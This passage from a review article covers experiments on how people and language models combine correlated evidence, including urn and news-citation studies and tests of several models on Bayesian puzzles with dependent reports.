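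Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024), in *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*, gave participants a task in which they had landed on one of two planets. Two thirds of the fish were blue on one planet and red on the other. Over ten turns, participants occasionally caught a fish. They also saw the latest judgments of two other players, B and C, and rated which planet they were on. The researchers compared three models of how each participant did this: a Level-0 learner, who uses only private evidence; a Level-1 learner, who is a naive learner; and a Level-2 learner, who allows for who could see whose judgments.

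In the first experiment, 146 people played with simulated partners. Each participant caught one red fish, while B leaned towards blue and C towards red. Some participants knew that C could see B's judgments. They should have concluded that C had strong evidence for red, since C had held to red despite B, and that they were probably on the red planet. Only 34% of them chose red at the end. Over the whole game, their ratings did lean further towards red than those of people who believed that B could see C, or who knew nothing about the link. If Fränken and colleagues had looked only at this average, they might have concluded that people generally correct for dependence. When they fitted the models to each person, the best fit was a Level-1 model for 48% of participants and a Level-2 model for 24%. (Both models allowed for people's tendency to repeat their previous rating. Versions without it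 fitted most of the rest.)

When all three players were real people, the results were mixed. In the second experiment, among the 21 participants who knew that C could see B, the Level-1 model fitted 62% best and the Level-2 model 10%. In the third, participants didn't know who could see whom. The Level-1 model fitted 41% best and the Level-2 model 23% when B and C were independent, but each fitted 29% best when C could see B. These percentages are rough because each condition had 21 or 22 people. Other network experiments also suggest naive learning. Enke and Zimmermann list Grimm and Mengel's work on belief formation in networks among the studies in which people's updating looks like correlation neglect.

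### When more reading makes people less accurate

*An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* tests the prediction that late naive learners do worse in dense networks, using 1,040 online workers in 260 groups of 40. Each person received a private signal that was right 69% of the time and guessed which of two options was correct. Participants had a 25% chance of seeing each earlier guess in half of the groups and a 75% chance in the other half.

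The last eight people in each group were right about 78% of the time in the sparse networks and 73% in the dense ones. Learning from others improved accuracy over the private signal alone by 8.7 percentage points in sparse networks but only 4.1 in dense ones. Naive learners would have been right about 88% of the time in sparse networks and 78% in dense ones. Rational learners would have been right at least 97% of the time in dense networks, so they could have done at most 3 points better in sparse ones.

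People were less accurate than even the naive model predicts, in part because they went against their own signals only 37% as often as naive learners would. Because people discounted others in this way, it is hard to estimate from accuracy alone how much they double counted. The difference between sparse and dense networks is better evidence. In the last eight positions, people went against their own signals about equally often in both, but when they did, they were right 82% of the time in sparse networks and 71% in dense ones.

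Dasaratha and He then removed the overlap in a follow-up with 624 people. The first 32 people in each group saw only their private signals, and later participants saw guesses only from those 32. This time accuracy rose with the number of guesses people saw, from 68.2% for those who saw a quarter of them to 72.5% for those who saw three quarters. This reversal is what one would expect if shared information caused the harm in the dense networks. The differences in both experiments are modest. If density had no effect, chance would produce gaps this large about 2% of the time in the main experiment and 4% in the follow-up.

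### Reading articles that cite the same expert

Psychologists have studied the same question with written claims instead of numbers. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave people short news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read four positive articles, each citing a different expert, and one negative article. For a second group, all four positive articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Participants then rated their agreement from 0 to 100.

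The table shows how much higher agreement was in the first two groups than in the third, along with results from later versions. Each experiment had 240 participants.

| Version | Four different experts | One expert cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News about the economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays about a tax | +12 | +11 |
| News, after participants had recalled the sources | +14 | +11 |
| News, only participants who had called separate sources more believable | +20 | +14 |
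| News about a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

If an expert's view counts only once, the last column should be zero, but in the first four rows it is close to the column for different experts. Most participants could pick out the names they had read, so they hadn't missed the repetition. Participants in the fourth row had even said beforehand that separate sources were more believable.

Yousif and colleagues conclude that people treated the two kinds of agreement alike, but their data are also consistent with a small correction. Calculated roughly from their test statistics, the average gap in the first three rows is 2 points, give or take 3 or 4. The 6-point gap in the fourth row isn't statistically significant either, but with only about 40 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Still, a full correction would have produced gaps of 12 to 20 points.

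In the bear story, by contrast, four articles about a single student's sighting were hardly more convincing than one.

### When people correct for a shared source

Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018), in *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, also found that people can discount repetition. In their first experiment, 123 participants judged whether a bag had been filled from a mostly red or a mostly blue urn. In each urn, five sixths of the balls were the main colour. Three informants said the bag had been filled from the mostly red urn, and then the participant saw a blue ball.

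How much the informants should sway the learner depends on what they saw and heard. If each drew a different ball and they didn't talk, the red urn has a probability of 96%. If all three looked at the same ball, there is one red ball against one blue ball, so the probability is 50%. If they drew different balls but spoke in turn, the third would have agreed with the first two whatever she drew, so only two of the three answers count and the probability is 83%. A naive learner would say 96% in all three cases. These figures assume that every informant names the likelier urn and goes by their own ball in a tie.

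Participants trusted the informants clearly less when all three had seen the same ball. Whalen and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between informants who spoke in turn and informants who had never talked, and a second experiment with 401 people showed the same pattern. Because the effect of speaking in turn is smaller, they designed a third experiment to magnify it. They added to each urn one ball of a colour found in no other urn, and had the third informant disagree with the first two. If she had heard the others, she would contradict them only if she had drawn that ball, so participants should believe her. If she hadn't heard them, she had probably just drawn a ball of the less common colour. As expected, the 124 participants sided with the majority less often when the informants had heard each other.

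These results seem to conflict with the studies of news articles, but a repetition could mean different things in the two kinds of task. When three people look at one ball, or four articles report one sighting, there is clearly only one observation. But four journalists who cite the same economist's forecast may have chosen that economist for a good reason. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, by Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, describes earlier studies in which participants often explained their answers by saying that a source cited by many people was especially credible. Some increase in confidence may then be justified, but nobody can say how much, because these tasks, unlike those with urns, have no exact posterior.

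The number of repetitions matters too. Connor Desai and colleagues showed people mock social-media posts about genetically modified crops, starting with one post in favour and one against. After three more posts in favour, confidence had risen whether the posts cited new experts or kept citing the first one. Over the next six posts, it kept rising for people who saw new experts but levelled off for those who saw the same expert. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, which used posts against the crops. The two experiments had 132 and 146 participants after exclusions.

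People do distinguish the two kinds of agreement once they have enough posts to compare, but the correction is only partial because the early rise from repeating one expert never went away. Connor Desai and colleagues also excluded participants who misremembered how many experts they had seen, so the result applies to people who had noticed the repetition. Even people who notice may not act on it consistently. Connor Desai and colleagues summarize a study by Alister and colleagues in which only 23% of participants consistently gave more weight to independent sources.

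### Knowing who read whom

In these experiments, people double counted even when they knew that their sources overlapped. Enke and Zimmermann's participants had calculated the overlapping messages themselves in the quiz, and Eyster and colleagues' participants knew exactly which answers the others had seen. People correct more reliably when the overlap is both prominent and complete, so that they can drop the copies, than when each message mixes old information with new and they have to separate the two.

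People who have to work out the overlap for themselves may have too little information to do so. In Fränken and colleagues' third experiment, participants had to say at the end who could see whom. When C could see B, 60% of them said so, but so did 31% when C couldn't. A Bayesian program given the same judgments did little better at telling the cases apart, because ten rounds of ratings contained little information about who was following whom. On average, it gave a 75% probability that C could see B when this was true and 60% when it wasn't.

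Being naive can even be an advantage in such a group. When C could see B in this experiment, the Level-2 model's answer slightly favoured the wrong planet, because the model is based on the assumption that B and C had reasoned correctly. Participants favoured the right planet on average. The answer of −2,046 in Eyster and colleagues' experiment also rested on the assumption that other people had reasoned correctly.

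These tasks only partly resemble what language-model agents do in a group. The experiment in which four people answered at once is set up like a debate, but every answer came with a new private number, whereas agents in a debate often get no new information after the first round. Chandrasekhar and colleagues' networks are closer in this respect, since the same people kept revising their guesses. In both cases, participants saw only numbers or guesses and couldn't check anyone's reasoning. An agent that reads a full argument can sometimes check it, and may then have good reason to accept the answer regardless of how many others have repeated it.

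The news articles and posts look more like what agents write, but they named their sources, and Yousif and colleagues printed the names in blue and underlined them. An agent that summarizes a web page may leave out the source, so its readers would lack the cue that people used when they did correct for repetition. A general warning about shared sources may not make up for the missing names. Enke and Zimmermann's hint worked because it pointed to the particular messages that overlapped, and they doubt that pointing out an overlap in one setting would help people notice it in another.

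## Experiments on whether people weigh others' information like their own

Even people who count every signal only once may give too little weight to signals that others found. Testing this requires two equally good pieces of information that don't overlap and differ only in who found them. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments in *Not Learning from Others*, and in all three, people relied more on information they had found themselves.

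### One urn, two people

The first experiment involved 500 adults in Chennai, India, who had about eight years of schooling on average. In each round, they guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red, knowing that every number from 4 to 16 was equally likely. They based their guesses on two sets of one, five or nine draws, putting each ball back before the next draw. In one round, participants drew both sets themselves. In others, a partner they had never met drew the second set, and the two talked before each made a private guess. Partners split the pay for accuracy equally, whoever made the guess, so neither could gain by keeping quiet or ignoring the other.

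Each extra red ball (red minus white) in the second set raised participants' final guess by an average of 0.52 balls when they had drawn the set themselves, but by only 0.24 when their partner had drawn it. A Bayesian trying to earn as much as possible would have raised their guess by about 0.72 in both cases, so discounting the partner's draws took people further from the best guess. One more draw of their own added 3.31 rupees to their expected earnings, while one more draw by their partner added only 0.57.

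Poor communication could have caused this. The conversations lasted 48 seconds on average, and in about half of them nobody mentioned the colours drawn. So in another round, the experimenter told each participant exactly what their partner had drawn. The rise was only 0.07, which was not statistically different from zero, and it reached 0.28 after the partners had also talked.

The table shows the main results from this experiment and two follow-ups. The last column is the partner's figure divided by the participant's own, so 1 means equal weight.

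| Condition | Own draws | Partner's draws | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chennai, 500 people: discussion | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Told by the experimenter | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Told, then discussion | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Chennai, 292 people: discussion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Told by the experimenter | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Watched the partner draw | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Online, 4,489 people: told | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
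| Watched the partner's draws on screen | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Watched both sets without clicking | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.96 |

The differences between conditions in Chennai are probably mostly noise. Discussion worked better than being told in the first experiment but worse in the second, which the pandemic cut short at 292 of a planned 800 people. Across all conditions in the second experiment, people gave their partner's draws 58% of the weight of their own at normal pay and 47% when pay was 50% higher. A fair summary is that strangers who meet in person give each other's draws about half the weight of their own, while people online who click to make their own draws give other people's about 80%.

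### What doesn't explain the gap

Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because people still discounted draws they had watched their partner make. The order of the information can't be the whole explanation either. When participants in Chennai learned their partner's draws before making their own, they still gave them less than half the weight of their own, and the online experiment randomized the order. When participants made no guess until they had seen both sets, the relative weight was 0.59, much as in the other conditions. This suggests that the discounting isn't only due to people resisting new information once they have committed to a guess, although this result on its own isn't statistically significant.

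The online experiment, with participants from the US and UK, tested several other explanations. Doubling the pay for accuracy made no detectable difference. Some participants knew that their partner wouldn't be guessing, so they had nobody to beat, but they discounted the partner's draws at least as much. Most people also seemed unaware that they were discounting. In a survey afterwards, 77% said they had treated both sets of draws the same, yet these people gave their partner's draws 15% less weight than their own.

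Memory may explain part of the gap. At the end, 60% of participants could recall their own last draws exactly and 55% could recall their partner's. Those who remembered both still gave their partner's draws 9% less weight than their own, a borderline statistically significant result. But Conlon and colleagues didn't vary memory experimentally, and people who remembered both may differ from the rest in other ways.

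The only change that clearly shrank the gap was removing the click that participants normally made to draw each of their own balls. When both sets appeared on the screen, labelled as theirs or their partner's, the difference fell to 4% and was no longer significant. This measure ignores the number of draws, so five red and four white balls count the same as a single red ball. Conlon and colleagues also fitted a model that takes the number of draws into account. In that model, people gave their partner's draws 22% less weight than their own even without clicking. A label alone may therefore have some effect, but making the draws oneself seems to add to it. An experiment that only changes the label on a piece of information could easily miss most of the bias.

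### Husbands, wives and strangers

The discount also depends on who the other person is. In *Learning in the Household*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) gave the Chennai task to 400 married couples. Husbands gave their wives' draws 46% less weight than their own, and 83% less when the experimenter told them what their wives drew. Wives gave their husbands' draws 10% less weight than their own, a difference that isn't significant.

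Men and women both discounted strangers' draws by about half, so the difference between spouses isn't a general difference between men and women. Skill doesn't explain it either, because husbands and wives did equally well when they worked alone, although wives wrongly expected their husbands to do better. In couples where the husband made more of the household's decisions, his draws had more influence on both spouses' guesses after a discussion. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the weight people give to information can depend on status even when status has no bearing on the information's quality.

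Each couple also had to agree on a joint guess, and these joint guesses gave the two spouses' draws about equal weight. Only half of the participants then repeated the joint guess in private. A group can therefore announce an answer that weighs everyone's information equally while some members still discount the others' information.

### How strong the evidence must be

In most earlier experiments, people saw what others had decided but not the evidence behind it. Participants took turns guessing which of two options was correct, after seeing a private signal and the earlier guesses. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 such experiments and found that the average participant went against their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong, given everything they had seen, were above 2 to 1, although any odds above even should have been enough.

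Suppose a participant's signal favours option A and is right two thirds of the time, giving odds of 2 to 1 for A. The participant should choose B if the earlier guesses favour B by more than 2 to 1. With Weizsäcker's threshold, the earlier guesses would have to favour B by 4 to 1. On the log-odds scale, this amounts to giving others' information half weight.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argued in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* that this threshold is too high. Weizsäcker had estimated the odds partly from how often each option and signal came up, although the experimenters had told participants the true probabilities. With the true probabilities and a slightly different set of 13 experiments (30,683 decisions), the threshold fell from a 68% chance of being wrong to 61%, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. This raises the relative weight in the example above from 0.5 to 0.61.

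The mistakes also looked less costly. When participants should have followed others, they did so 60% of the time but still earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid. When they should have followed their own signal, they did so 92% of the time and earned 93%. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues mention another experiment of their own, with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias towards one's own signal almost disappeared. Reluctance to follow others is therefore common in these games, but its size varies a good deal.

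### When a private signal contradicts the others

When people choose between two options, their choice shows how they weigh their own signal against others' only if the two conflict, because otherwise almost any weights lead to the same choice. In *Non-Bayesian Updating in a Social Learning Experiment*, De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues therefore asked students at University College London to state probabilities. The first student received a signal that was right 70% of the time and stated the probability that a good was valuable. The second student saw this answer and stated a probability, then received a separate signal, also right 70% of the time, and stated a new probability.

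De Filippis and colleagues measured each change in belief in log-odds, scaled so that a weight of 1 is correct for a 70% signal and a weight of 2 counts it twice. The median student gave the first student's answer a weight of 0.94. Students then gave their own signal a median weight of 0.96 if it agreed with the view they had just stated, but 1.70 if it contradicted it. A student who started at 70% and gave a contradicting signal a weight of 1.70 would end at 36%, although the two signals should cancel out and leave 50%.

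This asymmetry appeared only when one of the signals belonged to someone else. Students who received both signals themselves gave the second a median weight of 1.30 when it agreed with the first and 1.00 when it didn't, so a general habit of overreacting to contradictions can't explain the result.

De Filippis and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a contradicting signal makes people doubt the other person's reasoning. In their example, an adviser puts a project's chance of success at 70%, and you trust the adviser enough to settle on 65%. You then find evidence that on its own would justify 30%. The correct answer is 44%, because your 65% already allowed for the possibility that the adviser had made a mistake. If you now dismiss the adviser altogether, you end up at 30% because you have used your evidence twice, once to discredit the adviser and once to judge the project.

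They tested this with another 56 students. This time, the second student had to state the probability that the first had received a good signal. The second student's own signal should hardly change this probability, since it is a separate draw and the first student's answer is already known. But students stated a substantially lower probability when their own signal contradicted the first student's answer.

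### Overconfidence or double counting

People can become too confident by overrating their own signal or by double counting others' answers. Having several people answer in turn can distinguish the two errors, because the first person's signal gains weight in later answers only if people double count.

In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021) had participants state their beliefs in turn, each after seeing a private signal and all earlier statements. The results fitted a model in which people are overconfident, but not a Bayesian model or one in which people ignore the redundancy in earlier statements.

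This agrees with the one-at-a-time version of Eyster and colleagues' experiment, in which most people correctly relied on the latest answer alone. But people double counted severely in the version with four answers at once, so they don't handle redundancy well in general. In De Filippis and colleagues' experiment, students overweighted their own signals only when these contradicted someone else. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain this, because it would also make students overweight signals that didn't contradict anyone.

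### When imitation helps

An answer can be useful even to someone who already has all the evidence behind it. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, studied this with 606 participants, most of them in groups of eight. Each group had an urn of ten balls, six of them in the majority colour, which was either red or green. Everyone guessed the majority colour 20 times and received a new private draw after each guess. The four main treatments differed in what participants saw: only their own draws; their own draws and everyone's past guesses; everyone's draws; or everyone's draws and past guesses.

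Seeing others' guesses made people more accurate when the draws were private, because the guesses revealed something about draws they couldn't see. But it also helped when all the draws were public, where a perfect reasoner would ignore the guesses and double counting them could make people less accurate. It helped because people made mistakes in judging the draws, and others' guesses helped correct those mistakes. People relied on the guesses mainly when the numbers of red and green balls were nearly equal and it was hard to tell which colour was more common.

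Larger groups did better than groups of four only when all the draws were public. When people saw others' guesses but not their draws, groups of eight did no better than groups of four. This fits an earlier theoretical result, cited by Agranov and colleagues, that the speed of learning has a limit that extra members can't raise, even when the agents are Bayesian and always give their best current guess.

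How much weight a person should give another's answer therefore depends on what evidence each has and how well each reasons. Two people with the same documents have no private evidence to exchange, but each can still learn from the other's conclusion if their mistakes in reading are partly independent. However, Agranov and colleagues note that a similar experiment with pairs found no significant difference between people who could see their partner's guesses and people who couldn't.

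### Is a low weight a mistake?

People in the Chennai experiments were wrong to discount draws made by others. A ball that someone else draws is just as informative as one's own, and people who watched the draw had no reason to doubt it. The discount also cost them money.

When people see only an answer, some discounting is reasonable, depending on how often those who answer misread their evidence. If the other person has a 70% signal but answers against it a fraction *e* of the time, the answer points the right way with probability 0.7 − 0.4*e*. In De Filippis and colleagues' experiment, *e* was only 3.5%, which justifies a weight of 0.92. The median weight of 0.94 was therefore almost exactly right at first. Students erred later, when they overreacted to a contradicting signal. Half weight would have been correct only if about 24% of the first students had answered against their signal.

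People have more reason to doubt others' reasoning when those others have seen one another's answers. In Eyster and colleagues' groups of four, people would have earned more by ignoring everyone else's answers. Giving those answers little weight might have looked like a bias, but it would have protected them from other people's double counting. So a low weight is clear evidence of an error only if the experimenter knows how reliable the answers were.

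People don't seem to adjust their trust in others well to the situation. In *Selecting into social learning*, Nei and Vorjohann (2026) found that uninformed participants refused valuable information from others, while well-informed participants followed the crowd blindly. Because these mistakes go in opposite directions, the average weight participants give to others' information can hide both.

### What the measured weight means for a group

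In the theory of naive learning described earlier, *L* is the weight an agent gives to others' log-odds, with its own signal weighted at 1. The in-person results suggest that *L* is about 0.5. The experiments with yes-or-no choices give 0.5 to 0.6 when converted as in the example with two-thirds signals. In De Filippis and colleagues' data, the ratio of the median weight on the other student's answer to the median weight on one's own signal is about 0.55 when the answer and the signal conflict but almost 1 when they agree, so a single *L* is a simplification.

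The online results suggest a value of about 0.8. Conlon and colleagues' fitted model, which uses the log-odds scale that *L* requires, gives lower values of about 0.7 online and between 0.15 and 0.4 for discussing or watching in Chennai. The Chennai estimates are imprecise.

When everyone in a line reads everyone before them and *L* = 0.5, people in the line never learn more than they could from five independent signals, and they are overconfident from the fifth person onwards. At *L* = 0.8, the limit is 3.5 signals and overconfidence begins with the third person.

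## Tests of language models where the correct probability is known

Experimenters could measure people's errors in the urn experiments because they knew how much evidence each draw provided. Shao and colleagues did the same for language models. They generated 2,976 small puzzles with an exact posterior probability, asked six models for the probability in each, and measured how far each answer was from the correct one. Two models made almost no errors. The other four made different kinds of errors, and an instruction meant to prevent double counting helped some models and made others worse.

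### Six reports from two sources

Each puzzle has a hidden state, either yes or no. The prompt gives the probability of yes before any evidence, which is 25%, 50% or 75%. The evidence comes from two sources of the kind described earlier, which read the state independently. Each source's reading is right with probability *a*, and each of its three reports flips that reading with probability *e*. The model sees the six reports but not the readings.

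As before, every report is right 65% of the time, and only the correlation between a source's reports changes. It is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1, with 744 puzzles at each level.

The prompt explains this whole process, gives the numbers and labels each report with its source, so wrong answers can't be due to missing information.

The values given earlier for three agreeing reports come from comparing how probable the reports are in each state. If all three reports from one source say yes, the likelihood ratio is

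[*a*(1 − *e*)³ + (1 − *a*)*e*³] / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)³ + *ae*³].

The top line adds the probabilities of the two ways to get three yeses when the state is yes: the source was right and no report flipped, or the source was wrong and all three flipped. The bottom line does the same for a state of no. At a correlation of 0.3, *a* is 0.749 and *e* is 0.199, so the ratio is 0.387/0.135, or 2.87. Its logarithm is 1.05, compared with 0.62 for one report, so the three together are worth 1.70 reports. The formula reduces to the product of three separate reports' ratios at a correlation of 0, where *a* is 1, and to one report's ratio at a correlation of 1, where *e* is 0.

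When a source's three reports split two to one, together they count as exactly one report at any correlation below 1, because one yes and one no cancel out and the remaining report counts in full. Correlation therefore affects the weight of the three reports only when they all agree.

In one puzzle with a correlation of 0.3 and a starting probability of 50%, all three reports from the first source say yes, and the second source's three reports split two to one for yes. Together they are worth 2.70 independent yes reports, so the correct probability is 84%. A model that treated all six reports as independent would count five yeses against one no and answer 92%.

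### How much weight the models gave to agreement

The main test used Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. Shao and colleagues also tested two older models with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. The table shows the average weight each model gave to three agreeing reports from one source, expressed as the equivalent number of independent reports.

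| Model | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.06 | 2.99 | 2.87 | 3.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.54 | 3.23 | 3.19 | 5.51 |

Opus came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in all but two of the 2,976 puzzles, and Sol in all but one. In a separate test at correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, Shao and colleagues replaced one report with a new report from the same source, or with a word-for-word copy or paraphrase of an earlier report. Both models gave the new report exactly the right extra weight, handled the copy correctly, and treated the paraphrase almost identically to the copy. The prompt labeled the copy and the paraphrase as repeats, so the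 models didn't have to recognize them.

Haiku gave agreeing sources too much weight at every level of dependence. When the reports were copies, it gave them an average weight of 2.91, almost as much as three separate findings. If both sources say yes and the starting probability is 50%, the correct answer in that case is 77.5%, but a weight of 2.91 leads to 97%. At full dependence, the two sources contradicted each other in 330 of the 744 puzzles, so the correct answer was the starting probability. Haiku was within 0.001 of the exact posterior in 418 puzzles, so it must have got at least 88 of the other 414 right. Its average weight therefore combines some correct answers with severe overcounting.

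Qwen and Gemma overcounted even more. When the reports were copies, the average squared distance from the exact posterior was 0.097 for Qwen and 0.084 for Gemma, about three times the 0.030 that a model would get by treating all six reports as independent.

Luna made a different mistake by ignoring most of the evidence. More than half of its answers repeated the starting probability, and it gave three copies of a report far less weight than one report deserves. A researcher who looked only for overcounting would miss this mistake.

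A falling weight isn't proof that a model is correcting for dependence either. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.3, Haiku lowered the weight of agreeing sources by 32%, but it also lowered the weight of split sources by 25%, which should have stayed the same. Most of the change could therefore be general caution. To separate caution from correction, Shao and colleagues calculated

*D* = *w*₃(0.3) × *w*₂(0.6) − *w*₃(0.6) × *w*₂(0.3),

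where *w*₃ is the weight of an agreeing source, *w*₂ is the weight of a split one and the correlation is in brackets. *D* is zero if a model ignores the correlation or scales both weights by the same factor. The correct value is 0.428, and Opus and Sol both scored 0.431. Haiku scored 0.22 with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.51, so the test can't tell whether it corrected for dependence at all. Luna's score was close to zero.

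The table doesn't compare models under equal conditions. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, at a low setting, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off. Haiku could still write out its calculation in the answer, which seems to have made it more precise. When Shao and colleagues told it to show no reasoning, its average output fell from 189 tokens (word fragments) to 15, and its exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Its average weight on agreeing sources didn't clearly change, however, so it didn't clearly overcount more. Sol was still almost perfect under the same instruction. Qwen and Gemma always had this instruction, so their results may understate what they can do when allowed to write out their calculations.

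Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models' probabilities were coherent and whether the models could recover a posterior fixed from outside. Across different scenarios, models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated on evidence in a prompt, so near-perfect scores on Shao and colleagues' puzzles don't mean that models follow the rule in general. The results may differ partly because Shao and colleagues' prompt contains every number the calculation needs.

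### When the dependence is described only in words

Shao and colleagues also ran 998 of the puzzles without the values of *a*, *e* or the correlation. Instead, the prompt described the correlation between a source's reports as low, moderate, high or very high. It still gave the starting probability and the 65% reliability of each report.

Opus was now within 0.001 of the original exact posterior in 319 puzzles and Sol in 435. When they had the numbers, both were that close in all 998. Even the lower counts overstate how well the models did, because in 276 of the puzzles the reports cancel out and the starting probability is correct whatever the correlation. If both models got all of these right, as their answers suggest, Opus matched the exact posterior in only 43 of the other 722 puzzles and Sol in 159.

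Nobody can deduce a correlation of 0.3 from the word "moderate", so missing the exact figure isn't really an error here, and the average weights are more informative. Given the hidden numbers, the correct weights for agreeing sources were 1.70 for moderate correlation and 1.27 for high correlation. Opus gave them weights of 1.86 and 1.36, and Sol gave them 1.71 and 1.23. Opus and Sol made sensible guesses from the words alone, but Haiku's weight hardly changed between the two conditions, from 2.28 to 2.20.

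Even in this version, the prompt identified the source of every report and warned that reports from one source could be correlated. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can combine dependent evidence when the dependence is described to it. It doesn't test whether an agent that reads five similar answers would suspect a common source, or find out which answers share one. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the point that having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the other, for models that judge medical claims from several publications of the same clinical trial. Tests with more realistic texts, such as the duplicated news in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), are closer to what agents read, but the experimenter still supplies the provenance.

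### Telling a model to count each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tell it to use each source's earliest report, treat that report as 65% reliable and ignore the source's later reports, which stay in the prompt.

This rule is correct only when the later reports are copies. Shao and colleagues calculated its error in other cases without running a model, by applying the rule to every possible set of reports. Its average squared distance from the exact posterior is 0.045 when the reports are independent, 0.024 at a correlation of 0.3 and 0.012 at 0.6. Treating every report as independent would give 0, 0.009 and 0.021 in the same three cases. At a correlation of 0.3, counting each source once therefore produces a larger error than ignoring the dependence.

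The rule loses information in two ways. It ignores agreement within a source, and when a source's reports conflict, the result depends on which arrived first. In the puzzle with a correct answer of 84%, the second source's earliest report is yes, so the rule gives 77.5%. If that source's only no had arrived first, the rule would give 50%, although the evidence would be just as strong. A better rule counts each source once, using the majority of its reports. Its error is 0.019 for independent reports and 0.005 at a correlation of 0.3. Shao and colleagues calculated these figures but didn't give the majority rule to the models.

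The next table shows each model's average squared distance from the exact posterior, first without the count-once instruction and then with it.

| Model | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sol | 0.000 → 0.044 | 0.000 → 0.023 | 0.000 → 0.012 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| Haiku | 0.014 → 0.043 | 0.019 → 0.025 | 0.022 → 0.013 | 0.031 → 0.001 |
| Luna | 0.079 → 0.065 | 0.047 → 0.045 | 0.043 → 0.038 | 0.029 → 0.026 |
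| Qwen | 0.036 → 0.033 | 0.028 → 0.024 | 0.049 → 0.019 | 0.097 → 0.019 |
| Gemma | 0.025 → 0.050 | 0.029 → 0.030 | 0.042 → 0.029 | 0.084 → 0.041 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every puzzle, replacing their correct answers with the rule's. When the reports were independent, this raised their error by 0.044, a third of a perfect reasoner's Brier score. It also led them to choose the less likely state more often, which would cut their accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Haiku followed the rule nearly as closely. The instruction harmed Haiku's answers when the reports were independent, because its own answers had been good, and helped greatly when the reports were copies, because its own answers had been poor.

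### Following the rule and improving the answer

A developer who judged such an instruction by whether the model obeyed it would have been misled in these tests. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol matched the rule's answer in all 744 puzzles, Haiku in 727 and Luna in 165. But the instruction helped only Luna. Even Luna's 165 matches are weak evidence that it obeyed, because in 164 of them the rule's answer was the starting probability, which Luna tended to repeat anyway. In the 415 puzzles where the rule gave a different answer, Luna matched it once.

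A short piece of algebra shows how a model can fail to follow a rule and still improve. Let *b* be the exact posterior, *f* the rule's answer and *q* the model's answer. Then

(*q* − *b*)² = (*f* − *b*)² + (*q* − *f*)² + 2(*q* − *f*)(*f* − *b*).

The first term on the right is the rule's error, and the second measures how far the model's answer is from the rule's. The third is negative when the model's answer differs from the rule's in the direction of the correct answer. For Luna with independent reports, the three terms average 0.044, 0.034 and −0.013, which add up to an error of 0.065, compared with 0.079 without the instruction. The instruction moved Luna's answers away from the starting probability and towards the evidence, but they did not match the rule's answers.

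Whether the instruction helps therefore depends on how badly the model does without it and how dependent the reports are. A rule can't help a model that already answers correctly, and will make its answers worse wherever the rule is wrong.

Shao and colleagues also tried two gentler changes. The first was a note saying that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should neither overcount nor undercount them. At worst, the note raised the error of the four main models by 0.0002, but with copied reports it lowered Haiku's error by only 0.003, a tenth of the reduction from the count-once instruction. The second change grouped the reports under a heading for each source. This made little difference on average to the four main models, but when the reports were copies, it cut Qwen's error from 0.097 to 0.062 and nearly doubled Gemma's, from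 0.084 to 0.166. Source headings may help one model notice that reports share a source but lead another to give that source more weight.

Information about sources can also make a model undervalue evidence that isn't repeated. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Copies or Sources?*, using copies that add nothing and independent sensors whose exact posterior they could calculate. According to Shao and colleagues' summary, the results varied with the model and the setting, and statements about sources could weaken the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or up to about a fifth of the effect one 65% report should have. Gao and colleagues also tested model-written summaries, which fall between copies and new evidence but had no exact posterior.

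Outside such puzzles, developers rarely know the exact posterior. They can still measure whether an instruction helps by running the model with and without it on questions with known answers and comparing the Brier scores. Even the exact posterior would have some expected Brier score, and that part is the same in both runs, so on average the difference equals the change in squared distance from the exact posterior. This method takes more questions than the puzzles do, because chance affects each outcome. The comparison also has to use the same prompt and answer format as the real system, since even asking Haiku to omit its reasoning affected its answers.

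### What a model already believes

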